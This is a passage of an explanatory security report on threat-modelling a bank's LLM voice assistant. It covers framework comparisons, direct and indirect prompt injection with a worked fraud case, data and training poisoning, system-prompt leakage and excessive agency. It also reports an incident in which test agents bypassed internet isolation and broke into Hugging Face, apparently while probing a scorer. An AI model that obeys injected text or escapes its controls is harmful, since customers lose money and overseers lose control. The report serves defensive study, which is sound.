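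OWASP announced a separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. The LLM list covers the model as one component of an application, while the agentic list is for models that can call tools, remember things between sessions and trigger further events. Its entries include goal hijacking, tool misuse and memory poisoning.

Mend.io suggests deciding which list applies by asking three things about each AI component: whether it can call tools, whether it keeps anything between sessions, and what it can write to. The bank's assistant can call three tools, saves a note after each call, and can write to the notes and, through the transfer tool, to the ledger. It therefore needs the agentic list. It also needs the LLM list, because it can still quote the wrong fee. Respan reports that OWASP advises people to read both, since many real incidents fall between the two.

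### Catalogues, taxonomies and layers

MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the United States government, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. It arranges them by tactic (what the attacker wants to achieve at a given stage) and technique (how the attacker does it). Shostack notes that most of ATLAS's tactics overlap with those in ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on conventional systems.

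ATLAS is too large to read aloud in a meeting, so it is more useful once the team has found a threat and wants the details. If the bank worries that an intruder could alter its help articles, an analyst can look up how attackers have done similar things and turn those steps into a test or an alarm. An appendix to OWASP's 2026 list makes the lookup easier by matching each of the ten risks to nine other frameworks, including ATLAS.

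NIST's taxonomy classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge, and by the stage of the model's life when the attack happens. The 2025 edition distinguishes four goals: making a system unavailable, making it produce wrong results, extracting private information, and getting a generative model to do things its owner has restricted. The taxonomy is particularly helpful for reading research, because its standard terms help the bank compare the attacker a paper assumes with the bank's own callers.

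MAESTRO takes a different route and starts from the architecture. Huang (2025), in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, published by the Cloud Security Alliance, divides a system of AI agents into seven layers. At the bank, they would look roughly like this:

1. Foundation models: the rented language model.
2. Data operations: the help articles and customer notes.
3. Agent frameworks: the assistant program, and any libraries it uses to run the tools.
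4. Deployment and infrastructure: the servers.
5. Evaluation and observability: the logs and the tests.
6. Security and compliance: any AI that looks for fraud, which attackers may try to deceive as well.
7. Agent ecosystem: the callers, and any agents or services from other companies.

The team goes through the list of threats for each layer. Some entries apply directly to the bank, such as the one in layer 5 about private information leaking through logs. Others are irrelevant, such as attackers manipulating the prices of agents in an online marketplace. With dozens of entries, a team can spend much of its time ruling out the irrelevant ones.

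Huang argues that STRIDE is too narrow for agents and gives data poisoning as an example. This is only partly convincing, because corrupting data is a form of tampering, which STRIDE already covers, though the word "tampering" may not remind anyone to check the training data. His better example is several agents that influence each other, because a list built around single elements covers these interactions poorly. The bank has only one assistant, so it would gain little at present from a list that covers them. That would change if customers started sending their own AI agents to negotiate with it.

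The table compares the lists. The detail and effort ratings are Shostack's judgements, and "not rated" marks lists he left out of his comparison.

| List | Scope | Intended user | Detail | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIDE | Any system | Development teams | Not rated | Not rated |
| PHANTOM-B | The LLM parts of a system | Teams that use an LLM | Low | Low to learn, low to use |
| OWASP LLM Top 10 | The model as a component | Developers | High | Low to learn, medium to use |
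| OWASP agentic Top 10 | The model as an actor | Developers of agents | Not rated | Not rated |
| MITRE ATLAS | Attacks on AI systems | Teams that use an LLM | High | High to learn, high to use |
| NIST's taxonomy | Attacks on machine learning | Researchers, developers and evaluators | Not rated | Not rated |
| MAESTRO | Systems of AI agents, by layer | Security engineers, researchers and developers | Not evaluated | Very high to learn, high to use |

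Shostack rates his own tool as requiring the least effort, and his rating for OWASP refers to the 2025 edition. His assessment of MAESTRO deserves particular caution. He marks its best use, its detail and the distinctiveness of its threats as "not evaluated", yet rates it very hard to learn. He says this is because it does not follow the four-question framework, which is his own.

### A trial at one firm

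Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues tried three methods on a working system. They searched for papers in June 2025, found 337 candidates and narrowed them down to eight. From these they chose three methods meant for generative AI:

- The AI-as-a-Service framework groups assets into data, model, environment and process, and supplies STRIDE threats for each group.
- ADMIn works through attacks on data sets, models and inputs.
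- ThreatFinderAI adds prompts and ready-made models to the diagram. Its software then helps find threats in outside sources, including ATLAS and OWASP's AI Exchange.

The system belonged to a small or medium-sized firm and read customers' e-mails and PDF attachments to write market reports for them. Its diagram contained 10 processes, 7 data stores, 27 data flows and 2 outside parties. The researchers concentrated on four processes that used generative AI and on the flows into and out of them. They then checked which of OWASP's 2025 categories each method had found.

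| OWASP 2025 category | AI-as-a-Service | ADMIn | ThreatFinderAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | No | Yes | Yes |
| Sensitive information disclosure | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Supply chain | No | No | No |
| Data and model poisoning | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Improper output handling | No | No | No |
| Excessive agency | No | No | No |
| System prompt leakage | No | No | No |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable |
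| Misinformation | No | No | No |
| Unbounded consumption | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The AI-as-a-Service framework, which relies on STRIDE, missed prompt injection in a system that reads e-mail from outsiders. The bank's STRIDE table suggested the same weakness. ADMIn and ThreatFinderAI found the same four categories, but ThreatFinderAI placed sensitive information disclosure at seven points in the drawing and ADMIn at three.

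Five of the nine categories that applied were not found by any of the three methods. They include excessive agency, which OWASP now ranks third, and misinformation, which is near the top of OWASP's incident record. A wrong figure in a market report seems an obvious risk in this system, but it can happen without an attacker, and all three methods focus mainly on attacks. The scope may explain some of the other omissions. For example, improper output handling happens where another program receives the model's output, and much of that lay outside the four processes in scope.

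Seven members of the firm's development team then rated the methods on a six-point scale for seven qualities, such as the effort required and whether the method revealed threats they would otherwise have missed. ThreatFinderAI scored highest on all seven qualities. Every method scored lowest on threats that involve people's behaviour. One developer called prompt injection "a real eye-opener", and another asked for templates, a short introduction and a connection to the team's ticket system.

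However, the developers had not used the methods. They had read a report by the researchers that included the comparison with OWASP's categories, so any agreement between their ratings and the comparison is weak confirmation. The researchers also had to decide which OWASP category each threat belonged to, and they studied one system at one firm.

Using the OWASP list as the measure also limits the study. A team that walked through the drawing with that list would consider every category by definition. The study did not try this or measure whether the threats were serious. It does show that a method built for generative AI can leave out half of a well-known list, so the bank shouldn't assume that a specialised method makes the general lists unnecessary.

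### Sound, and a rule for choosing

These lists contain little about sound. OWASP's 2026 edition includes instructions hidden in audio under prompt injection, which is useful if the bank adopts an audio-language model. PHANTOM-B lists images, websites and documents as carriers of hidden instructions, but not recordings. MAESTRO's threats for layers 3 to 7 include nothing specific to speech. The trial by Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues used only written material.

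The list also has to cover threats other than hidden instructions. A cloned voice may deceive the speaker verification software without containing any instruction for the language model. STRIDE covers such threats fairly well despite its age, because its categories do not depend on the medium. A cloned voice is spoofing, and an account balance that a flatmate overhears is information disclosure. But STRIDE has no obvious category for a transcription error that turns "fifteen" into "fifty", which again involves no attacker.

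The bank can cover the gap by asking four questions of its own about every arrow in the drawing that carries sound:

- Who or what could have made this sound?
- Who else can hear it?
- Could the software hear different words from the ones a person would hear?
- Who keeps a copy?

A sensible rule is to start with the shortest lists that cover everything in the drawing, and to add another only when the drawing gains something they do not cover. The bank would start with STRIDE for every element, PHANTOM-B for the model and the four questions for sound. Because the assistant has tools and a memory, the team should then read both OWASP lists to check for threats it has missed. It does not need ATLAS or NIST's taxonomy until someone has to design a test or make sense of a paper. The NIST taxonomy becomes more important if the bank starts training its own model, and MAESTRO becomes worth the effort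 once several agents work together.

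## Hostile instructions, poisoned data and compromised components

Now that the bank's team has chosen its lists, it can start recording threats. The ones below reach the language model through a caller's words, a document, training data or another company's software. For each, the team writes down the entry point, the mechanism, the precondition, the effect and a question to ask about the drawing.

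### Direct and indirect prompt injection

In direct prompt injection, the attack is in the caller's own words, which share the context window with the system prompt. If a caller says she is testing the line for the fraud team and asks the assistant to skip the confirmation step, her words can make the model more likely to request a transfer than to refuse. She needs only a phone and time to keep trying. The effect depends on what the tools can do, so the drawing is used to work out what a caller could get done if the model did everything she asked.

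Hostile text can manipulate a model without looking like a command. Shostack imagines an expense claim with a story about a grandmother who found it better to approve out-of-policy expenses than to argue with her employees. He expects a 2026 model with no other controls to approve a stay at the Ritz. An attacker can also get past many filters by spreading the attempt over several messages, and a telephone call has plenty of turns for this.

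Indirect prompt injection enters through material that the program fetches while working for somebody else:

1. The attacker writes text where the application will later read it, such as in an email, a web page or a payment reference.
2. A legitimate user makes an ordinary request.
3. The program fetches the material and adds it to the context window.
4. The model computes its output from the whole window, and the attacker's text changes the tool request it writes.
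5. The program runs the request with the user's or the bank's permissions.
6. The user gets a reply that sounds normal.

The attacker must be able to write somewhere the application reads, and must guess roughly what the assistant can do. The attack usually harms the user who made the request. For the system diagram, the team asks which items in the context window an outsider could have written, and which tools the model can call while those items are in the window.

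*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to manipulate AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments.

These attacks are hard to notice because the reply in step 6 sounds normal. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. A fake marketing email in the inbox contains the attack. The assistant marks a message about a contract deadline as read, leaves it out of the summary, and presents the rest as if nothing had happened. Most agent software keeps a record of tool calls, but Dziemian and colleagues consider these records too long and complex for people to check in practice. The bank's callers have no such record and hear only the assistant's voice.

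### Why a model cannot reliably separate instructions from data

The system prompt and any hostile text reach the model together, in what *Explaining prompt injection* (Rijo, 2026) calls "one undifferentiated sequence of tokens". Developers put markers around the system prompt and the user's words, and train the model to give the system prompt more weight. But the markers are tokens in the same sequence, and the training only changes probabilities, so a sufficiently persuasive or unusual passage can still outweigh the system prompt.

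Better markers would also not solve the problem that some stored data contains instructions the bank wants the assistant to follow. For example, a customer note might read, "Hard of hearing, please repeat all numbers." A note asking the assistant to use a new savings account looks much the same. If the model ignored every instruction in the notes, it would ignore the request to repeat numbers too. The bank needs to know who wrote each note and what that person has the right to ask for, and the words alone don't establish either.

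Training has helped more with direct attacks than with indirect ones. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed against about 0.05% of direct attacks by the company's automated attacker and an average of 3.77% of indirect attacks. The two tests may not be equally hard, but a gap in this direction makes sense because in an indirect attack the user has asked the model to work with the hostile material, so the model can't simply ignore it. OpenAI admitted in December that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

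### How injection differs from jailbreaking

Moia and colleagues found that researchers often use "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" interchangeably. Shostack's example of a direct injection is a user who gets instructions for making napalm by presenting them as something a grandmother used to teach. This report would call that a jailbreak. Asking who is speaking and who is harmed makes the two easier to tell apart.

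| | Who supplies the text | What it gets around | Who usually suffers | At the bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | The user | Refusals that the developer trained into the model | Third parties, or the developer's reputation | A caller gets advice on laundering money |
| Direct prompt injection | The user | The application's instructions | The firm running the application, or its customers | An impostor gets a transfer without confirmation |
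| Indirect prompt injection | Someone other than the user | What the user and the application asked for | The user | A stranger's text redirects a customer's transfer |

The distinction matters when the bank chooses a model. A supplier may advertise that jailbreaks almost never work on its model, but that is little evidence that the model will stop fraudulent transfers. No developer trains a banking assistant's model to refuse transfers, because moving money is an ordinary request, so the attack only has to change where the money goes.

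### A hostile customer note

Suppose a fraudster writes to the bank in a customer's name. The fraudster complains about a late statement and adds, in the style of a branch memo, that the customer's savings are now in a different account, giving the account number. A clerk pastes the letter into the customer's notes.

On Thursday the real customer calls, passes the identity check and says, "Move five hundred pounds to my savings." The program adds her notes to the context window. The model takes the account number from the pasted letter, and the assistant asks, "Shall I send five hundred pounds to your savings account?" She says yes, and the program sends the money to the fraudster.

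Both obvious safeguards worked as designed. The identity check passed because the caller was the customer. The confirmation step failed to protect her because the assistant named the account by its label, which the fraudster had changed.

After the call, the assistant saves a summary that reads "Customer confirmed transfer to savings account" and includes the fraudster's account number. The notes now contain the number twice, and the second copy looks more trustworthy because the bank's software wrote it and the customer appears to have approved it. If a clerk later becomes suspicious and deletes the letter, the summary remains, and the model can take the number from it the next time the customer asks to move money to her savings.

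Replacing the model wouldn't help, because the hostile text is in the notes and the program loads them on every call. To remove it completely, the bank has to find every note derived from the letter, which is much easier if each note records its source.

In the threat model, the team could record the case like this:

- Entry point: a letter that staff paste into the notes.
- Mechanism: the program loads the notes on each call, and the model takes the account number from them.
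- Precondition: a clerk pastes the letter without marking it as a customer's words, and the program accepts a payee that appears only in the notes.
- Effect: the customer loses money, and the false number survives in later summaries.
- Question: which stores does the assistant both read and write, and how could an outsider's words get into them?

Hostile text in a help article could reach more callers than hostile text in a customer note. A note enters the context window only when that customer calls, but an article enters it whenever the search selects it for a caller's question. If 3% of the bank's 10,000 daily calls concern overdraft fees, one altered article on the subject could reach 300 callers a day until somebody corrects it. Articles are harder to alter, though, because normally only the bank's editors can change them.

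### How often indirect injection succeeds

Published rates vary from nearly zero to nearly 100%, depending on the model, the task and especially how many attempts the attacker gets.

Dziemian and colleagues ran a public contest for Gray Swan, a firm that tests AI systems. Over three weeks, 464 people made 271,588 attempts against 13 models from late 2025, and 8,648 of them (about 3.2%) succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants could see the conversation so far and knew the exact action they had to cause, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the results as an upper bound for single-turn attacks.

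This is only partly convincing. Real attackers usually know less, but in most of the contest's scenarios the final reply also had to conceal the attack for it to count. A thief who just needs the money to arrive before anyone notices has an easier task.

Gray Swan has repeated the contest several times in 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Developers also publish results on Gray Swan's benchmark. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes Anthropic's figures for one attempt and for up to 15 attempts. VentureBeat reports Anthropic's results for an older model that operated a computer screen without extra safeguards. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested seven models on 1,024 browser tasks. It started each task with a fixed injection, then revised the text in response to the agent's behaviour, making up to 64 attempts in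 all.

| Model | Test | First attempt | Repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan's benchmark | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a screen | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | *BrowseSafe++* | 2.05% | 30.66% within 64 |
| GPT-5.5 | *BrowseSafe++* | 0.49% | 65.23% within 64 |
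| Kimi K2 | *BrowseSafe++* | 0.59% | 95.41% within 64 |

The bank can't calculate the last column from the one before it. If attempts against Opus 5 were independent, the chance of at least one success in 15 would be 1 − (1 − 0.002)^15, or about 3.0%, compared with the measured 2.0%. For Opus 4.6, the same formula gives almost certain success within 200 attempts, compared with the measured 78.6%. This is probably because some tasks resist nearly every attempt while others fail quickly.

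*BrowseSafe++* also shows that testing with a fixed set of attacks can be misleading. Kimi K2 looks safer than Sonnet 5 on the first attempt, but fails more than three times as often once the attacker can revise the text. A bank that replays a list of known injections and sees few succeed therefore learns little about its risk from a persistent attacker.

Attacks on Sonnet 5 succeeded more often when they aimed only to change the answer (40.57%) than when they aimed to change something in the application (7.90%). *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested hostile text in industrial documents and found a similar pattern. Attacks succeeded in 1,953 of 3,000 trials (65.1%), and attempts to falsify the output had the highest success rate in every task, at 74% to 97%. The bank should therefore worry about what a planted passage could make the assistant tell callers, even if the transfer tool is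 well protected.

The measured success rate also depends on how a test counts successes. In *INFUSE* (2026), the rate was 19.6% of attack runs when a language model judged whether the agent had been compromised, and 15.4% when a set of fixed checks was used.

Safeguards around the model can lower the rates further. The Decoder reports that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios when Opus 5 ran in Anthropic's software. Without safeguards, Anthropic measured an attack success rate of 3.70% for the same model with extended thinking. The bank runs its assistant in its own program, so it can't assume that the assistant will match the lower rate.

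Even a low success rate may not deter an attacker who can try cheaply. At 0.2% per attempt, he would need 500 attempts on average for one success. If each attempt is a one-penny payment with a hostile reference, that costs him £5. This is a rough estimate, since the bank's attacker sees less than a contestant does, and a payment only counts as an attempt if the customer calls and the assistant reads the reference. But a success could empty an account, so the bank shouldn't treat 0.2% as negligible.

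### Poisoned data

Prompt injection works through the context window. Poisoning corrupts the material a model learns from or looks up, and three groups of people can do it.

| | Training data | Fine-tuning data | Retrieval store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely attacker | Anyone who can publish on the web | A contractor who writes examples, or a caller whose transcript the bank trains on | Someone who can edit or submit a document |
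| Entry point | Web pages that the supplier collects | Examples for further training | Help articles and customer notes |
| Mechanism | The model learns to link a chosen phrase to a chosen behaviour | The model learns such a link, or a general bad habit | The search selects the attacker's passage and the program adds it to the window |
| Precondition | The pages pass the supplier's filters and the behaviour survives later training | The examples pass review | The passage closely matches what callers ask |
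| Effect | Every firm that uses the model inherits the behaviour | Only the firm that uses this version inherits it | Wrong answers or actions until someone removes the passage |
| Question for the drawing | What does the supplier disclose about its data? | Who wrote the examples? | Who can change what the search finds? |

Poisoning a retrieval store overlaps with indirect injection, but the passage doesn't need to contain an instruction. It can be a help article that gives a false overdraft fee. This kind of poisoning is also the easiest of the three to reverse, because the bank can delete the article. Behaviour that the model has learned is stored in its weights, the numbers set during training, and nobody can simply find it there and delete it.

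*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known experiment on poisoning training data. The researchers tested whether an attacker could poison a model with a fixed number of documents. Earlier researchers assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data, which becomes unrealistic for large models because they train on so much text.

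The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens. These documents were meant to teach the models to produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise. The researchers measured the effect by comparing the output's perplexity, a score of how improbable the text is, with and without the trigger. An increase of 50 indicates visibly degraded text.

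The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising the score by more than 200. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens and 0.0035% of the smallest model's. If success depended on the percentage, the largest model should have needed about 20 times as many documents as the smallest.

Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The number of poisoned examples again mattered most, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack.

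Shostack summarises the finding as roughly 250 documents "across a very wide variety of model sizes", and applies it to planted behaviours in general. That goes beyond the evidence. The 250-document result concerns making a model produce gibberish, which Souly and colleagues chose partly because they could measure it without further training. Making a model send money to a particular account when it sees a phrase is much more complicated and might require more documents. The largest model tested had 13 billion parameters, and Anthropic, which took part in the study, says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger ones.

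The experiment also stopped before the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, so it doesn't show that the behaviour would survive in a product. In a separate test, the researchers planted a switch from English to German in a 6.9-billion-parameter model, and further training on clean data gradually weakened it. The researchers placed the documents in the training data themselves, but Anthropic argues that getting documents into a supplier's data is the main obstacle for real attackers.

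For the bank, an attack through the supplier's training data also requires someone to get the trigger into the context window. A strange string of characters is hard to say over the phone clearly enough for transcription to reproduce it exactly. A payment reference could carry the string more easily. If the trigger only made the model produce gibberish, the attacker would ruin some calls and gain nothing else.

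The threat would be more direct if the bank fine-tuned the model on its call transcripts, because anyone with a phone could then contribute training examples. An attacker's 250 calls would be only 2.5% of one day's traffic. Souly and colleagues' figure of 250 comes from training from scratch, so it isn't an estimate of how many calls an attacker would need here. But it suggests that a large volume of honest calls wouldn't necessarily stop a small number of hostile ones from affecting the model.

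### Compromised components

The bank runs its own transcription, speech synthesis and speaker verification, and each may use a model that someone downloaded from a public site. The bank may overlook the risk from these files because it rents its language model.

An attacker with write access to a model file can alter its weights. An attacker without access can upload a changed copy under a similar name, which works if a developer doesn't check the source. The altered model can perform normally in tests and misbehave only on inputs the attacker chose. For example, a speaker verification model might accept one particular voice for every account. The team should ask where each model file came from and how they would notice if it had been changed.

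A model file's format can be a threat even if the weights are sound. Some older formats, including Python's pickle, can contain code that runs when the file loads. Once somebody loads such a file on a bank server with useful access, the attacker can use that access, which is far worse than a faulty transcript. Newer formats such as safetensors store only the numbers and a description of them. For each downloaded file, the bank should check whether loading it can run code and what that code could reach.

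Third-party tools and connectors enter a system when a developer installs them, and new code enters with every update. In September 2025 the security firm Koi Security reported that postmark-mcp, a free connector that let AI agents send email, had worked as advertised for fifteen versions. The next version secretly copied every outgoing message to an address that the connector's developer controlled. The attack relied on users who trusted the earlier versions and installed the update, so a review at the time of first installation would have found nothing wrong. It needed no prompt injection or mistake by the model.

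Ordinary faults in third-party software can do similar damage without an attacker. Moia and colleagues cite a flaw in an open-source component of ChatGPT that exposed users' names, email addresses and payment addresses. The drawing of the system should show what each outside component can read and send, and who decides when it changes.

The supplier of a hosted model can also update it, retire it or route some requests to a different model without any action by the bank. This can happen if the bank calls the model under a general name or if the supplier reserves the right to substitute another. Even an improvement can change how the assistant words a confirmation or chooses a tool, so the bank's earlier tests may no longer apply.

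Anthropic discloses one such arrangement for Opus 5, in which safety classifiers can trigger a fallback to the older Opus 4.8. In an evaluation that VentureBeat identifies as a test of browser agents, attacks succeeded 31.5% of the time against Opus 4.8 without safeguards and with extended thinking, compared with 3.70% for Opus 5. Banking calls may rarely trigger the fallback, but a bank that chose Opus 5 for its resistance to injection would want to know when a different model had answered. The question for the drawing is therefore which model version handled a given call, and whether the bank's logs would show it.

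## Leaked data, harmful actions, false answers and runaway costs

The bank worries about hostile input because of what the assistant might then tell a caller or do to an account. The assistant can also read out the wrong balance, debit the wrong person or run up a large bill when nobody has attacked it. The team therefore also follows the arrows that lead away from the model, and records each threat's mechanism, precondition and effect, along with a question about it.

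### Four routes for a leak

| Route | Mechanism | Precondition | Effect at the bank | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data in the context window | The model repeats something this caller should not hear | The program loads more than the caller may know | A customer hears what staff wrote about her | Why is this item in the window at all? |
| Hidden instructions and tool descriptions | The model repeats or paraphrases text the developers meant to hide | The caller can keep asking | An impostor learns which transfers skip a check | What would an attacker gain from reading all of it? |
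| Material memorised in training | The model reproduces training text, or its answers reveal that a record was in the training data | Someone trained the model on private data | A caller obtains part of another customer's complaint | Who has trained the model on customers' words? |
| Shared caches and embeddings | One customer's request retrieves or reveals another's data | Customers share a store | A caller hears a stranger's balance | What keeps customers' entries apart? |

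Leaks from the context window are the simplest, because the program has already fetched the data. Suppose a branch clerk writes "Possible fraud, do not tell the customer" in a customer's notes. The customer calls and asks, "Is there anything on my account I should know about?" The note is the most relevant thing in the window, so the model may well include it in its answer to this ordinary question. Prompt injection can cause the same leak.

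### Why hidden instructions should not hold secrets

Suppose the bank's developers want to let branch clerks skip the identity check when they call on a customer's behalf. They put a passphrase in the system prompt and tell the model to skip the check for anyone who says it. The model can only recognise the passphrase if it is in the context window, and anything in the window can end up in a reply. An instruction to keep the passphrase secret only adds more text to the window, so it can't guarantee that the model won't reveal it.

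In *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026) tested how well such instructions work. They gave each of 363 models a random 16-character code and told it never to reveal the code in any form. An AI agent steered by a researcher then tried to talk each model into revealing it. The agent succeeded with 296 of the 346 models that the researchers were able to test, or about 86%.

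One leak counted as a success, however many attempts it took, so 86% is not the chance that a single caller would succeed. The code was also meaningless, and a model might be less likely to reveal something labelled as a password. On the other hand, the researchers counted only exact copies of the code. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) defines a leak more broadly, including paraphrases and instructions that an attacker pieces together over several questions.

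More than half of the successful attempts involved a language other than English, usually French, so a bank that tests its assistant only in English could easily miss this kind of leak. This doesn't show that switching languages works better than other methods, because Serpa and colleagues began with translation requests and stopped testing each model once it had leaked.

Telling a model to keep its instructions private seems to help very little. In *Just Ask*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this on four leading models whose system prompts they knew. A plain instruction not to reveal the prompt lowered the quality of the extracted text by 6.0%, and a prompt that described known types of attack lowered it by 18.4%.

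Zheng and colleagues also report recovering the hidden prompts of all 41 commercial models they tested, but this evidence is weaker. They usually didn't have the actual prompts to compare with, so they counted an extraction as successful if repeated attempts gave similar results. But a model can make up similar text each time, and about a quarter of the models named the wrong developer.

OWASP's 2026 entry on hidden context exposure also covers tool descriptions and retrieved policies. As Invicti quotes it, the contents of the window "should not be considered a secret". OWASP rates the severity of a leak from informational to critical, depending on what an attacker can do with it. At the bank, a leaked instruction to discuss only banking is harmless. An impostor who learns that transfers under £50 need no confirmation can send £49 several times. Leaking the passphrase is worse, because anyone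 who learns it can skip the identity check.

Meiri (2026), in *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026*, reports that attackers increasingly map an application's tools and limits before they attack. Meiri wrote this for Akamai, which sells a firewall for AI, but the advice to expect such probing still seems sensible. The bank's team can imagine publishing the system prompt and tool descriptions on the bank's website. Any control that would then stop working depends on information that the model cannot reliably keep secret.

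### Memorised text and shared stores

A model can memorise parts of its training text, especially passages that appear many times. Suppose the bank later fine-tunes its rented model on calls from customers who have fallen behind on their loans. A caller might then start a sentence that resembles one of those calls, and the model might complete it with a real customer's details. Researchers call this training-data extraction.

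Membership inference reveals less, but it can still do harm. The attacker already has a piece of text, such as a neighbour's letter to the bank, and tests whether the model assigns it an unusually high probability. A positive result shows only that the letter was probably in the training data, but if the bank trained the model only on letters from customers in arrears, the attacker has learned that the neighbour is probably in arrears.

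Moia and colleagues list both as attacks that require no access to the model's internals but take several exchanges. They do not give success rates, so the bank cannot use their review to judge how likely either attack is. Both are probably harder for a caller who hears only a synthetic voice than for someone who can send text to the model directly and inspect the probabilities behind its replies. The team should also check whether the contract allows the supplier to train on the context windows it receives, because that would put customers' words into training data without the bank deciding to do so.

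A cache meant to save money can leak one customer's data to another. It stores answers so that the program can reuse them instead of calling the model again. Thousands of callers ask "What's my balance?" in exactly those words. If the cache looks up answers by the question alone, the second caller hears the first caller's balance.

A cache can leak information through response times even if it never returns a wrong answer. Some suppliers store the computation for recently processed text, so a request that begins with the same text gets a faster reply. If customers share this cache, an attacker can send a guess, time the reply and work out whether someone else recently sent the same words. Moia and colleagues list this as another attack that requires no inside access.

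Embeddings are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, and search software compares them to find passages related to a question. If the bank keeps every customer's notes in one index and forgets to filter by account, a search on one caller's question may return another customer's notes. An attacker may also be able to reconstruct text from its embedding. Moia and colleagues include this attack, called embedding inversion, but assume the attacker has inside knowledge of the system. The bank should therefore treat a stolen index almost as seriously as stolen notes.

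### When other software interprets the model's text

Text from a model can do direct damage when another program treats part of it as a command. Suppose the assistant program looks up payees by pasting a name from the model, in single quotation marks, into a database query. A customer asks to pay Sean O'Brien. The database treats the apostrophe as the end of the name and cannot parse "Brien", so the search fails.

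The customer's innocent request has exposed a serious flaw. An attacker who can influence the name could put a working database command after the apostrophe. Moia and colleagues call this prompt-to-SQL injection, after SQL, the language most databases use for queries. They also list remote code execution, in which an attacker prompts the model to write code and a program runs it.

The bank's callers only hear the assistant, and speech synthesis would simply read a stray command aloud. But the model's text also reaches the screens of the bank's staff:

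- **Browser:** a clerk opens a call summary that contains a link to an image. Some viewers fetch the image automatically, and the address they request can carry a customer's balance to whoever controls the link.
- **Terminal:** an engineer reads the logs in a text window that obeys control codes. A code hidden in the model's text could move the cursor or conceal the line that records a transfer.

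According to Invicti, OWASP added both routes to its 2026 entry on improper output handling. Serpa and colleagues list a 2024 case in which a message planted in a public Slack channel caused Slack AI to leak data from private channels through a malicious link.

These attacks are possible only when a program interprets the model's text and the check before that step is missing or faulty. The effect depends on what the program can access, so even a model with no tools could cause the loss of a database. When making the drawing, the team asks where each piece of the model's text goes and whether anything there could treat part of it as a command.

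### Too many tools, too much permission, too little approval

Excessive agency concerns commands that the bank has deliberately allowed the model to give, whereas output handling concerns text that a program mistakes for a command. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* attributes the problem to excessive functionality, permissions or autonomy, and the bank's transfer tool could have all three.

Suppose the bank buys a payments package whose transfer tool can also change a customer's address, which the assistant doesn't need to do. A customer mentions that she is staying with her sister for a month, the model changes her address, and her next bank card goes to the wrong house. Removing the address function would have prevented the mistake.

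A tool that only makes transfers can still have too much permission. If it can debit any account and the model gets one digit of the customer's account number wrong, the money may come from a stranger's account. OWASP gives a similar example of a tool that should read one user's documents but connects through an account that can open everyone's.

Restricting the tool to the caller's own accounts would prevent that error, but not a transcription error that turned "fifteen hundred" into "fifty hundred". The tool would then take £5,000 from her account instead of £1,500 without exceeding its permissions. She could catch the mistake only if the program told her the amount and waited for her approval.

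The team therefore needs to ask which functions the assistant never uses, whose accounts each function can access, and which actions should require someone's approval. OWASP's definition applies regardless of why the model malfunctioned, and its list of common triggers includes hallucination and prompt injection.

An agent may also pursue its assigned task by harmful means. In July 2026, during an internal test of hacking skills, OpenAI agents bypassed the controls that isolated them from the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes "dangerous actions that no human directed". METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 700 agents took part, apparently mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked.

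OpenAI had reduced the safeguards for the test, and the agents' task was to exploit software, so the incident is a poor guide to how often a banking assistant would misbehave. It is still a good reason to base the threat model on what an agent can access as well as on its assigned task.

### What restrictions cost

Larry Maccherone, who argues that an AI system needs freedom to repair its own security holes, also told ReversingLabs that nobody can approve an agent's behaviour in advance, because the agent generates it afresh on every run. Instead of adding more approval gates, he would have the system detect failures quickly and adapt so that they don't happen again.

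This argument is less convincing for a bank transfer, because the program can hold the request until the customer approves the payee and amount, without having to predict everything the model might do. Learning from a failure may protect later customers, but the first customer may already have lost money.

His objection is stronger for card blocks. Suppose a customer calls at two in the morning to report a stolen purse. If the assistant needs a clerk's approval to block her card and the clerks start at nine, the thief has seven hours to spend her money. A mistaken block is a nuisance, and an impostor could request one out of spite, but the bank can usually fix it by issuing a new card. The bank could reasonably let the assistant block cards without a clerk while requiring more approval for transfers.

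### From a false answer to a wrong action

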